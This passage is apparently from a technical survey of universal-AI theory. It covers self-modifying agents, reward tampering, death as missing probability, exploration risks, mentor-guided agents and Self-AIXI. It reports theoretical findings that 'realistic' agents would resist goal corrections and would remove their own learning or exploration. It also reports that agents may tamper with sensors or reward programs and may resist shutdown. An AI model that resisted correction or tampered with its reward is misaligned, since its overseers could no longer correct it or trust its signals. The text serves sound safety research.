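Let u and π be the current utility function and policy, let u′ and π′ be the ones that the modification would install, and let h′ be the history h a o. The three value functions differ only inside the brackets:

Hedonistic: V(h, a, u′) = Σₒ ρ(o | h a) · [ u′(h′) + γ V(h′, π(h′)) ]

Ignorant: V(h, a, π′) = Σₒ ρ(o | h a) · [ u(h′) + γ V(h′, π(h′)) ]

Realistic: V(h, a, π′) = Σₒ ρ(o | h a) · [ u(h′) + γ V(h′, π′(h′)) ]

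The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent scores the whole future with its current utility function, but assumes its current policy will keep choosing its actions. The realistic agent also scores the future with its current utility function, but predicts the actions its new policy would take. Orseau and Ring's 2011 formula for self-editing agents is equivalent to the realistic one.

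Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug, one of the texts it can submit replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent earns 0.5 a step while it plays properly, so keeping its goal is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. After the switch, the agent is indifferent between moves. Suppose its play then earns nothing by the old utility function. The switch is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 by the new utility function and 0 by the old one. The values in the table start from the step after the choice, when the change takes effect.

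| Agent | Its value for keeping the goal | Its value for switching | Choice | Actual result by the old utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Switches | 0 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either | 5 or 0 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0 | Keeps its goal | 5 |

The ignorant agent wrongly values switching at 5. Its formula does not account for a change of policy, so the agent expects to keep playing good chess after the switch.

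### What Everitt and colleagues prove

Theorem 14 shows that no policy has a higher hedonistic value than one that installs the always-1 utility function at every step. Under such a policy, every term in the sum is 1, so the total is 1/(1 − γ), the maximum. The theorem requires only that the agent can choose this function. The result also holds for a hedonistic agent that predicts changes to its own policy.

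It is less clear what a hedonistic agent does after the switch. Everitt and colleagues worry that it might care only about surviving to enjoy its utility, which would make it hard to stop, but they also allow that it might not mind being shut down. The second outcome seems to fit the literal definition better, since a utility function that is 1 for every history is also 1 for a history in which someone destroys the machine. But the agent would have a reason to resist if it stopped receiving utility once destroyed, or if someone might restore its old utility function.

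Theorem 15 shows that two policies have the same ignorant value if they differ only in the self-modification they make after some history, provided that all available policies ignore past modifications when they choose actions. The proof follows from the formula, in which π chooses the next action whatever π′ is. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore modify itself or not, and it may accidentally replace itself with something useless. Everitt and colleagues expect this of agents, such as AIXI, whose designers assumed that actions can never affect the agent. A robot of this type might drive into a rock and wreck its computer because it expects to go on choosing well afterward.

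Theorem 16 is the main result. Suppose modification independence holds and the agent's first policy is optimal under the realistic value function. Then at every later step, whatever the agent has observed, its current policy chooses an action as good as the one the first policy would choose, judged by the original utility function.

The proof goes step by step. Suppose an agent with an optimal policy is considering a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. Every observation has a positive probability, so this flaw lowers the successor's expected value below that of the original policy, and the agent won't choose it. For example, suppose a successor is as good as the original except after an observation that has a probability of 0.01, where it would lose 2 units of value. With γ = 0.9, adopting it would lower the expected value by 0.9 · 0.01 · 2 = 0.018, and a perfect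 maximizer rejects even a loss this small.

The agent can still adopt a different program that behaves equally well, or one that would behave badly only after histories that the agent will never reach. Neither change makes it better off, because computation takes no time in this model, as in Orseau and Ring's 2011 model. Hibbard had proved an earlier version of the theorem in *Model-based Utility Functions*, for an agent that changes its policy only for a strict gain, in an environment that can neither read nor write its program. That agent never rewrites itself. However, Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's argument also works for ignorant agents, because an agent that requires a strict gain won't make a rewrite it is indifferent to. Theorem 16 rules out harmful changes no matter how the agent breaks ties.

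Under the theorem, the agent preserves its utility function but may still corrupt the observations that go into it. The realistic chess agent won't set its utility to 1, but it may tamper with the chess program so that the program reports wins that never happened. Preventing that would require something like Hibbard's model-based utility. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it and how. A real agent would have to learn this, and until it did, it would be no safer than an ignorant one.

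### Agents that are slightly less than perfect

A perfect maximizer rejects even the flawed successor that reduces value by only 0.018, but a real agent might not notice so small a loss. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines how much harm such mistakes can do. It uses Everitt and colleagues' policy-modification model with the realistic value function and considers four imperfections: slightly wrong choices, a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs and too much impatience. The table gives the greatest possible loss for the first three, measured from step t onward without discounting for the steps already past. The most any agent could earn from that point is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

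| Imperfection | Meaning of ε | Greatest loss | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | At the start, the chosen action's value is within ε of the best | The smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1−γ) | 0.01 at step 1, about 1 at step 45, 10 from step 67 |
| Utility function | Each step's utility is off by at most ε | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 |
| Beliefs | The probability of any set of next observations is off by at most ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 1.65 |

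Only the first loss grows with time. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs still maximizes perfectly by its own standard. Theorem 16 therefore applies, and the agent keeps its original error without adding to it, because it does not adopt successors that are worse by that standard.

The same is true of an impatient agent, although its constant loss can be very large. Suppose the agent uses γ = 0.9 when the correct discount is 0.99. It values seven steps of perfect utility followed by nothing at 5.2, and seven steps of nothing followed by perfect utility forever at 4.8, so it chooses the first. Under the correct discount, the two are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so the agent loses about 86. The general bound for this case is about 87.

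An agent that makes slightly wrong choices has no such protection. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) · δ at step 1. If the agent tolerates a loss of ε at the start, then δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). Tětek and colleagues give a simple example in which such a loss occurs. The agent has two actions, a good one with utility 1 and a bad one with utility 0, and it runs through a series of policies, each of which installs the next. The first 66 policies take the good action and all later ones take the bad one, so the agent gets no utility from step 67 on. With γ = 0.9, the loss as judged at the start is 0.9^66 · 10, or slightly less than 0.01.

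Lighter discounting makes the decline slower. With γ = 0.99 and ε still a thousandth of the maximum, the bound reaches a total loss after about 690 steps instead of 67.

The bound is an average over possible histories, and in an unlucky one the agent can fail much sooner. Suppose the first observation is a rare one with a probability of 0.001. An agent with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 may adopt a successor that takes the worst action forever after this observation. The successor would then lose 9 units of value, but its expected cost is only 0.009. (The printed version of this example attaches the bad behaviour to the common observation, which would cost far more than ε.)

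The bound alone does not show that self-modification is the cause. A single fixed policy could also take the good action for 66 steps and the bad one forever after, and its choice at the start would be within 0.01 of the best. The comparison with an agent that keeps its code works only if that agent is within ε of the best on every step, not just the first. This is a reasonable assumption for an agent that keeps using the same nearly reliable method of choosing actions, but a successor may use a different method that has no such guarantee.

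How serious the decline is depends on why the agent discounts the future. By the agent's own discounted standard, the total loss is never more than ε. If the designers care that little about later steps, they have lost almost nothing. But they may have added the discount only to make planning easier, in which case it hides a loss they care about. Tětek and colleagues also stress that their results describe the worst case and that many agents would do much better. Their model lets the agent adopt any policy and gives nobody a way to correct it. They doubt that knowing it makes mistakes would help the agent much, because it would make similar mistakes when reasoning about them.

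Setting ε to 0 gives Theorem 16 again, with a shorter proof. This version holds with probability 1 rather than for every sequence of observations, and Tětek and colleagues regard the difference as real. But the difference matters only if some observations have probability 0, and both papers define beliefs in a way that rules this out.

### Keeping a wrong goal

Theorem 16 applies to any utility function, including one that the designers got wrong. Suppose the designers of the chess agent discover that it wins by exploiting a fault in its opponents' software, and they want to install a utility function that counts only fair wins. The agent expects a utility of 5 if it keeps its goal and perhaps 2 if it accepts the new one, both measured by its current utility function. A realistic agent would not choose the correction, even if it understood what the designers had meant. Everitt and colleagues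 do not let others change the agent's goal in their model, but they expect that a realistic agent would resist if someone tried. Corrigibility is AI researchers' term for an agent's willingness to accept such corrections.

An ignorant agent would not resist correction, because it assigns the same value to being corrected and to being left alone. But this indifference also allows it to damage itself.

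The same conflict arises when an agent learns its values gradually. Suppose learning replaces the utility function of the robot that gives tea a probability of 0.6 and coffee 0.4. If the robot is realistic, it still judges its future actions by today's probabilities, so serving tea is worth 0.6 and serving coffee 0.4. If it asks the guest, it will serve tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4, for an average value of 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52. Serving tea without asking is worth 0.6, so by today's probabilities the robot does better if it rewrites itself to stop learning.

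Dewey's formula avoids this because learning happens inside one fixed utility function. The robot scores each future with the probabilities it would have in that future, so asking is worth 1, as before. A realistic agent would then protect its rule for learning as it would any other goal, even if the rule were faulty.

Exploration has a similar problem. Designers often make an agent take occasional random actions so that it does not settle too early on a wrong model of the world. By the agent's current estimates, these actions are usually worth less than the ones it would otherwise choose, so a realistic agent may remove the part of its program that produces them.

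A commenter in *value learners and wireheading* observes that we call such behaviour "forward thinking" when we approve of the earlier self's values and "self-sabotage" when we side with the later self. Theorem 16 always uses the earlier self's values as the standard.

### Tampering with a reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, revised 2021) brings the same idea closer to practical machine learning, where the reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer and people may train or update it while the agent is running. The agent can tamper with this program, with the feedback that trains it, or with the information the program receives about the world. Tampering with that information corresponds to the delusion box.

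"Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" describes current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function), a method to keep an agent from tampering with the program that computes its reward or with that program's training. The agent plans with its current reward function and ignores the rewards a later version would give. The paper traces the idea to earlier work by Schmidhuber, Dewey, and Orseau and Ring, and to the 2016 paper on self-modification.

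The running example is a grid with one diamond and three rocks. The reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. If the agent could rewrite the reward function so that each rock also counted as +1, it could then push everything into the goal area and receive a reward of 4. The current function gives that arrangement 1 − 3 = −2 and gives the diamond alone 1. An agent therefore has a reason to rewrite the function if it maximizes the rewards it receives, but not if it evaluates its plans with the current function.

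Like the realistic value function, this method does not protect against false information, so an agent could still place a picture of a diamond in front of the sensor that feeds the reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues credit Hibbard with a creative way to avoid the delusion box, but note that he showed only how it works in specific cases. To get more general results, they use causal diagrams, as Majha and colleagues did. In these diagrams, an agent can have a reason to influence something only if arrows lead from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. If observations affect the reward only through the agent's later actions, its only reason to influence them is to make them more informative.

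Such a diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. Whether tampering would benefit the agent depends on the actual probabilities.

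## 2016 to 2025: death as missing probability

The value functions in the last section assume that the agent will go on receiving observations. AIXI's universal mixture does not guarantee this, because some of its programs stop printing, so the probabilities it assigns to the next observation sum to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Jarryd Martin, Everitt and Hutter proposed interpreting the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die.

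### Two definitions of death

After a history h and an action a, the semimeasure loss of an environment ν is

L(h a) = 1 − Σₒ ν(o | h a)

If ν returns 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and nothing otherwise, the loss is 1/4. A policy chooses each action based on a history that ends in an observation, so if no observation arrives, it cannot choose another action and the interaction ends. Martin and colleagues count this as the agent's death. The definition can describe any sequence of death probabilities, because for each one, some semimeasure has exactly those losses.

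A more familiar way to model death is a state that the agent can enter but never leave. Take an environment with missing probability and add one new observation, "dead", which has a reward of 0. Its probability is L(h a), and once it has appeared it repeats forever, whatever the agent does. The probabilities now add up to 1. Theorem 5 shows that every policy has the same value in the new environment as in the old one. The new observation adds a single term to the recursive value function,

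L(h a) · [ γₜ · 0 + V(dead) ]

and V(dead) is also 0, because every later reward is 0. An agent that maximizes value therefore behaves in the same way in both environments. It acts as if death paid a reward of 0 on every step, although its definition never mentions death.

The equivalence holds for the recursive value function but not for Hutter's older definition, which ignores any life that ends. Leike and Hutter chose the recursive version because it makes near-optimal behaviour easier to compute, and declined to debate whether a real environment can end. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the interpretation of missing probability as death to the agent's policy. If the policy's action probabilities add up to less than 1, the missing probability is the chance that the agent fails to act and ceases to exist.

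### What happens when every reward shifts

In an environment that never ends, adding the same amount c to every reward raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same. If the agent can die, a policy gains c only on the steps the agent lives through, and the value of death stays at 0.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent gets a reward of 0.5 on every step. Its life is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so it avoids death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the same life is worth −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5, and the agent prefers to die.

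Martin and colleagues prove that AIMU, which knows the true environment, avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death if rewards are never negative (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available (Theorem 8). Both results assume that at least one action has a value other than 0.

Their theorems cover only certain death, but a shift can also change how much risk an agent accepts. Suppose an action pays r and kills the agent with probability p before the reward arrives. Repeating it forever has the value

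V = (1 − p) · (r + γV), which gives V = (1 − p)r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

The table compares a safe job that gives a reward of 0.5 per step with a risky one that gives 0.6 and has p = 0.1, again with γ = 0.9.

| Change to every reward | Safe job | Risky job | Immediate death | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 2.8 | 0 | Safe job |
| −0.45 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | Risky job |
| −1 | −5.0 | −1.9 | 0 | Death |

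In the second row, both jobs still give a positive reward, but it is so small that the agent gains little by living longer. A designer can avoid these effects by adding the death state explicitly and shifting its reward along with the others. If every step after death gives a reward of −1, dying has a value of −10, and the agent chooses the safe job again.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a tripwire, a safeguard that stops an AI once it becomes dangerously capable. Other tripwires require someone to specify a condition that the AI must not violate, and a clever enough AI might get around it. An agent with negative rewards needs no such condition, because it will destroy itself once it is competent enough to find a way. They concede that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself would be a serious design problem.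 For example, with the numbers above, if dying took three steps of effort at −0.5 each, the value of dying would be about −1.4, compared with −5 for living on, so the agent would make the effort whatever the side effects for anyone else.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) objects instead that an agent of this kind is fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts itself down rather than doing its work. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) offers a possible answer, which is to give an AI the primary goal of shutting itself down with an off switch and the next-best goal of being helpful if it fails to. The paper acknowledges that such an AI might still accumulate power while it cannot shut itself down, possibly to gain access to the switch.

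### Survival as evidence of safety

AIMU knows its chance of dying, but AIXI has to estimate it, and the only direct evidence it will ever have is that it is still alive. Suppose AIXI gives equal weight to two worlds that are identical except that one is safe and in the other it dies with probability 0.1 on each step. Each step it survives multiplies the dangerous world's weight by 0.9 and leaves the safe world's unchanged. After it survives 20 steps, the ratio of the dangerous world's weight to the safe world's is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. The probability of the dangerous world has then fallen from 50% to about 11%, and the agent's estimate of its chance of dying on the next step from 5% to about 1.1%.

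This can change what the agent does. Suppose the danger comes only from the risky job in the table, and the agent does not know whether the job is dangerous. Doing it forever is worth 6 if it is harmless and 2.8 if it is dangerous. If the agent considers both equally likely, the average is 4.4, so it takes the safe job, which is worth 5. But if someone makes it do the risky job for 20 steps and it survives, the average rises to 5.7, and the agent will stay in that job by choice. AIMU, which knows the job is dangerous, would leave at the first opportunity.

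Martin and colleagues prove a general version. Any risky environment has a safe counterpart, which divides the probabilities of the possible observations by their sum so that they add to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3. The counterpart makes the same predictions about everything except death. By Theorem 10, the weight of the risky environment relative to its safe counterpart never rises, and it falls each time the agent survives a risk of death. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent cannot learn from that.

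Theorem 11 also shows that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero even in a risky world, whatever actions it takes. The proof shows that the total expected squared difference between the mixture's predictions and those of the safe counterpart is at most K · ln 2, where K is the counterpart's Kolmogorov complexity. For a counterpart with a 100-bit description, this bound is about 69. The theorem describes what happens as time goes to infinity, but few agents in a dangerous world survive for long. At a constant risk of 0.1 per step, about 1 in 38,000 survives 100 steps.

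This confidence can be justified. If 1,000 agents start in safe worlds and 1,000 in dangerous ones, about 1,122 are alive after 20 steps. Of these, 122 are in dangerous worlds, or 11%, which is the probability each survivor assigns to being in one. Those 122 are too confident, but they could not have learned this from anything they observed.

Survivors misjudge the danger when their initial weights are wrong. If dangerous worlds were in fact 100 times as common as safe ones, 92% of the survivors would be in danger, but each would still put the probability of danger at 11%. Observations tend to shrink ordinary errors in the initial weights, but not this one, because the agents that would have made the correcting observations no longer exist. The same selection of survivors kept AIXI from expecting deletion in Orseau's teleportation experiment.

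AIXI's confidence also applies only to risks it has run. Martin and colleagues imagine an agent that can either keep walking safely or jump off a cliff and die. AIXI never jumps. While it walks, it receives the same observations whether the cliff is fatal or harmless, so the relative weights it gives those two worlds do not change. It becomes certain that it will live forever if it keeps walking, but still believes that a jump might kill it.

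### Missing probability as ignorance

A program can stop printing for reasons unrelated to the agent's destruction, and it can represent the destruction of a robot's body without stopping, for instance by returning a black image on every later step. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They propose that a program that stops printing has only stopped making predictions. On this reading, the missing probability measures what the agent does not know about the next observation, and the agent still expects some observation to come.

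A semimeasure ν then stands for a set of ordinary probability distributions, called its core, which contains every distribution that gives each event at least the probability ν gives it. The missing probability may go to any continuation of the history at which it went missing. For example, if ν assigns 1/2 to 0 and 1/4 to 1, leaving 1/4 missing, the true probability of 0 could be anything from 1/2 to 3/4.

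An agent that faces a set of distributions needs a rule for turning them into one value. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, from the theory of imprecise probability. For a utility function u that is never negative, it is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 upward

The Choquet integral adds up, over all levels b, the probability that utility reaches at least b. Suppose the observation 0 is worth 1 and the observation 1 is worth 0.2. Utility is certain to reach every level up to 0.2, which contributes 0.2 · 1 = 0.2. Only the observation 0, which has probability 0.5, reaches the levels from 0.2 to 1, which contributes 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4. The total, 0.6, is also the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the core. A known theorem guarantees this equality for semimeasures of this kind, so an agent that maximizes the Choquet integral prepares for the worst case that its beliefs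 allow. The table shows the alternatives for the same example.

| What happens to the missing 1/4 | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| The agent dies and gets 0 | 0.55 |
| The worse observation gets it (Choquet integral) | 0.60 |
| The two observations share it in proportion to their probabilities | 0.73 |
| The better observation gets it | 0.80 |

The Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals the recursive value function if there are finitely many possible rewards, all nonnegative, and 0 is one of them (Theorem 11 of the paper). Under these conditions, the worst thing that can follow a missing observation is a reward of 0 forever, which is what the death reading assigns. An observer therefore cannot tell from AIXI's choices which reading is right.

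The two readings part when the lowest possible reward is not 0. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions, where action 1 pays 1 and is safe, and action 2 pays 2 but ends the interaction half the time before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1 on either reading. On the death reading, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. On the ignorance reading, the worst continuation still pays 1 on every step, because no lower reward exists. The value V of always taking action 2 is then

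V = ½ · (½ · 2 + ½ · V) + ½ · 1, which gives V = 4/3

so the agent chooses action 2.

Negative rewards can make the agent suicidal only on the death reading. Suppose rewards originally lie between 0 and 1, and subtracting 1 moves them to between −1 and 0. On the ignorance reading, if γ is 0.9, an action that certainly ends all predictions is now worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10 instead of 0. A life at −0.5 a step is worth −5, so the agent stays alive, as it did before the shift. The shift lowers the Choquet value of every policy by the same 10 units, so the agent's choices don't change.

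Wyeth and Hutter also show that the Choquet integral equals ordinary expected utility if each history that stops gets the utility of its worst infinite continuation. The death reading is more flexible because a designer can give a history that stops any utility, such as a high one when the agent dies after completing its task. However, under mild conditions on the utility function, a program can approach the Choquet value from below, while this can fail for the death reading when some rewards are negative.

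Neither reading is clearly correct. The death reading makes an agent's desire to survive depend on where its designers happened to set zero on the reward scale. The ignorance reading avoids this but needs a rule for handling ignorance, and Wyeth and Hutter concede that the reading itself does not justify assuming the worst. They suggest that sharing the missing probability among the remaining predictions might be better justified.

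The ignorance reading also makes the growing belief in survival look much less strange. The calculation is the same, but it now compares a model whose probabilities for the next observation sum to 0.9 with one whose probabilities sum to 1. The second model has made better predictions, so a learner should trust it more. The drop from 50% to 11% is a selection effect only if the missing tenth was a chance of dying.

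### Why thorough explorers don't last

An agent can also fail in an environment whose probabilities always add up to 1. Orseau and Ring's survival agent could stop exploring before it knew which actions were safe, and AIXI can also stop too early. Exploring more to avoid this is dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent that explores enough to be sure of learning the best policy eventually destroys itself in any environment where it keeps having the chance.

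Their standard is asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its own value and the best possible value shrinks to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires only that the average gap shrinks to zero. Both versions measure the gap from the agent's present position, so an agent that has fallen into a pit counts as optimal if no agent could do better from there. AIXI meets neither standard, but a few agents designed to explore more do.

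The main step in the proof is the Try Everything Lemma. Suppose a situation that a program can recognize occurs infinitely often. Then a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out any computable plan, for any number of steps, infinitely often from that situation. The lemma assumes the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value does not approach the maximum.

To see why the lemma holds, suppose an agent keeps passing a red switch but presses it only three times. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the fourth press and gives the maximum reward forever after it. This environment is computable relative to the true one, and the agent never observes a difference between the two. In the second environment, the best policy is to press the switch again, but the agent never does and so loses substantial value. The agent is therefore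 not asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The same argument works for any finite number of presses.

Suppose each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent. The chance of surviving 500 presses is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. Theorem 1 applies this reasoning to every event. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent stops getting recognizable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. Theorem 2 is a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents, which only need to try things in situations that make up a lasting share of their time.

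Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible to it. The word fits a robot that can no longer move, since almost any robot that can act freely in the physical world can find a way to wreck itself. It doesn't fit a chess program, which never had that ability. They also admit that destruction could become inaccessible for odd reasons, without any real loss of capacity. A fence around the only cliff seems to be such a case. They leave "destroyed" undefined, partly because the theorem holds for any definition. Another reason involves a case like Orseau's copied agents. If an agent starts a copy of itself on another machine before the first one fails, then under some theories of identity it would have survived.

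This result makes AIXI's tendency to stop exploring look more like prudence than a defect. Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, …. Its discount factor γ is 0.9, and they multiply values by 1 − γ, so a constant reward of 1/2 has value 0.5.

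At step 0, action 1 yields a reward with probability 1/4. Trying it once is worth 0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5, so a Bayesian agent explores. But if it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never yield a reward becomes 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 102/103 · 0.45 + 1/103, about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If action 1 begins to yield rewards at step 101, the agent will never find out. An asymptotically optimal agent would keep trying and find them, but the same persistence would make it keep pressing the red switch.

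### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Much reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always get back to any earlier state, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor whenever it expects to learn enough from doing so. They prove that the probability of Mentee handing over control goes to zero, and that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor.

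They tested Mentee with AIXIjs on a 10-by-10 grid. Some cells held dispensers, which gave a reward of 1 three times out of four, and each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The proof shows only that Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee could still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it had drawn the wrong conclusions from its observations.

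Later work tries to close this gap by making the agent wary of anything new. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) can match its mentor while avoiding any unprecedented event up to a chosen level of complexity, with a probability its designers can set as high as they like. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) obtains a related guarantee for a narrower class of environments. Its agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations, and the share of steps on which it asks goes to zero.

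Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect from the reward scale alone. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's mixture also allows a large negative reward −L. Suppose the agent averages 0.9 per step and considers a new plan that would give a reward of 1 forever if it works. If failure meant a reward of 0 forever, the agent would accept a risk of up to 10%. If failure might mean −100 forever, it accepts at most about 0.1%. The mixture always contains environments that behave normally until some new kind of event and then give −L forever after. These are the reverse of the environment with the red switch, where one more press led to the maximum reward.

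The agent hands control to a mentor when its best option is worth −1 or less, and also at random times that become rarer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that its performance catches up with its best mentor's, and that the agent's own policy never causes a simply describable event before a mentor has caused it. The guarantee depends on how good the mentors are. It also applies to good events, so the agent leaves simple but useful discoveries to its mentors.

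Their agent still needs a rule for missing probability, so for simplicity they count a missing reward as 0. They expect similar results if the agent instead rescales its probabilities to add up to 1. They also describe a version in which all modelled rewards stay between 0 and 1 and a missing reward counts as −L. This version again uses a Choquet integral, and its agent's caution comes entirely from the programs that stop printing.

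## 2015 to 2026: universal agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its observations but not its own actions. An agent that is part of its world could predict its actions from its past, as it predicts other events, and other agents could predict them too. But a Bayesian learner can only learn what its set of hypotheses contains, and AIXI's set doesn't include AIXI itself, because no program can compute AIXI.

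### A set of hypotheses that contains its own agents

Adding the missing agents one by one doesn't work. Suppose each of two players has a list of policies the other might follow, and plays the best response to a weighted mixture of them. If player 1's best response is missing from player 2's list, we can add it. But this changes what player 2 expects, so player 2 may now have a different best response, which is missing from player 1's list. Adding that policy changes what player 1 expects, and so on. The players need lists that already contain the best responses to those same lists.

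Finding such a list matters because of a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If a mixture gives the truth some positive weight, the theorem guarantees that the mixture's predictions about the whole future converge to the true probabilities. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used this theorem in 1993 to show that Bayesian players of a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Their result doesn't cover two AIXIs, since neither gives any weight to the other's policy.

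Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this problem in 2015 with reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program ever halts. An ordinary oracle can't answer such questions about programs that consult it, so they require a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult it. Each question is whether a program T, which may flip coins, outputs 1 with a probability greater than a number q. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than q and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

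The random answers prevent contradictions. A program could query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that some oracle satisfies these conditions for all programs at once. Two players of matching pennies could both consult it about each other, and each would learn only that the other shows heads half the time.

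In *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2015), Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor replaced AIXI's environments with programs that can consult a reflective oracle. The best agent for this larger set is also a program that consults the oracle, so the set includes worlds that contain the agent. A year later, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means a program's successive guesses eventually settle on the oracle's answer, though nobody can tell when they have settled. Exact AIXI is not limit computable, although a version that comes within a fixed margin of the best value is. The agent with the larger set of hypotheses is therefore easier to approximate. Wyeth and Hutter call the use of reflective oracles an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedding.

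### Self-AIXI

An agent that can represent its own policy can also use predictions of its behaviour in place of a search for the best plan. Elliot Catt, Jordi Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues introduced such an agent, Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). It has a mixture ξ of possible environments, like AIXI, and a second mixture ζ of policies that it might be following. After history h, it takes the action a with the highest value Q(h, a), where

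Q(h, a) = Σₒ ξ(o | h a) · [ r(o) + γ V(h a o) ]

V(h) = Σₐ ζ(a | h) · Q(h, a)

The second line of AIXI's formula has a maximum over actions, so AIXI searches through every possible plan. Self-AIXI compares only its possible next actions and assumes that it will then behave as ζ predicts. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, similarly trains a network to predict the moves that a short search will select, then uses the network to improve the next search.

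For example, suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.5, which ends the game, or practise for no reward. If it practises, it can use its new skill on the next step for a reward of 1 or waste it for 0. With γ = 0.9, AIXI values practice at 0.9, so it practises. Self-AIXI values practice at 0.9z, where z is the probability ζ assigns to the agent using the skill, so it practises only if z is above 5/9. If z starts at 0.3, it takes the 0.5. But whenever Self-AIXI chooses between immediate rewards, it takes the larger one. Once ζ has learned this from other situations, z rises and the agent practises. Its history then shows that it also takes rewards two steps away, which helps ζ predict that it will take rewards three steps away.

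Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions. The main one is that ζ gives positive weight to Self-AIXI's own policy, so that the agent comes to predict itself correctly. But ζ must also make sensible predictions about situations the agent avoids, because an agent that always takes the 0.5 in the example may predict its own actions perfectly and never find out what it would have done after practising.

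Catt and colleagues did not show that a mixture containing Self-AIXI's own policy exists. Reflective oracles provide such a mixture, as Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor proved in *Limit-computable grains of truth for arbitrary computable extensive-form (un)known games* (2025).

Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Its actions change only the weights in ζ, and its observations change only those in ξ. It therefore can't conclude from its own behaviour that another machine running the same software will probably behave the same way.

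### One mixture for actions and observations

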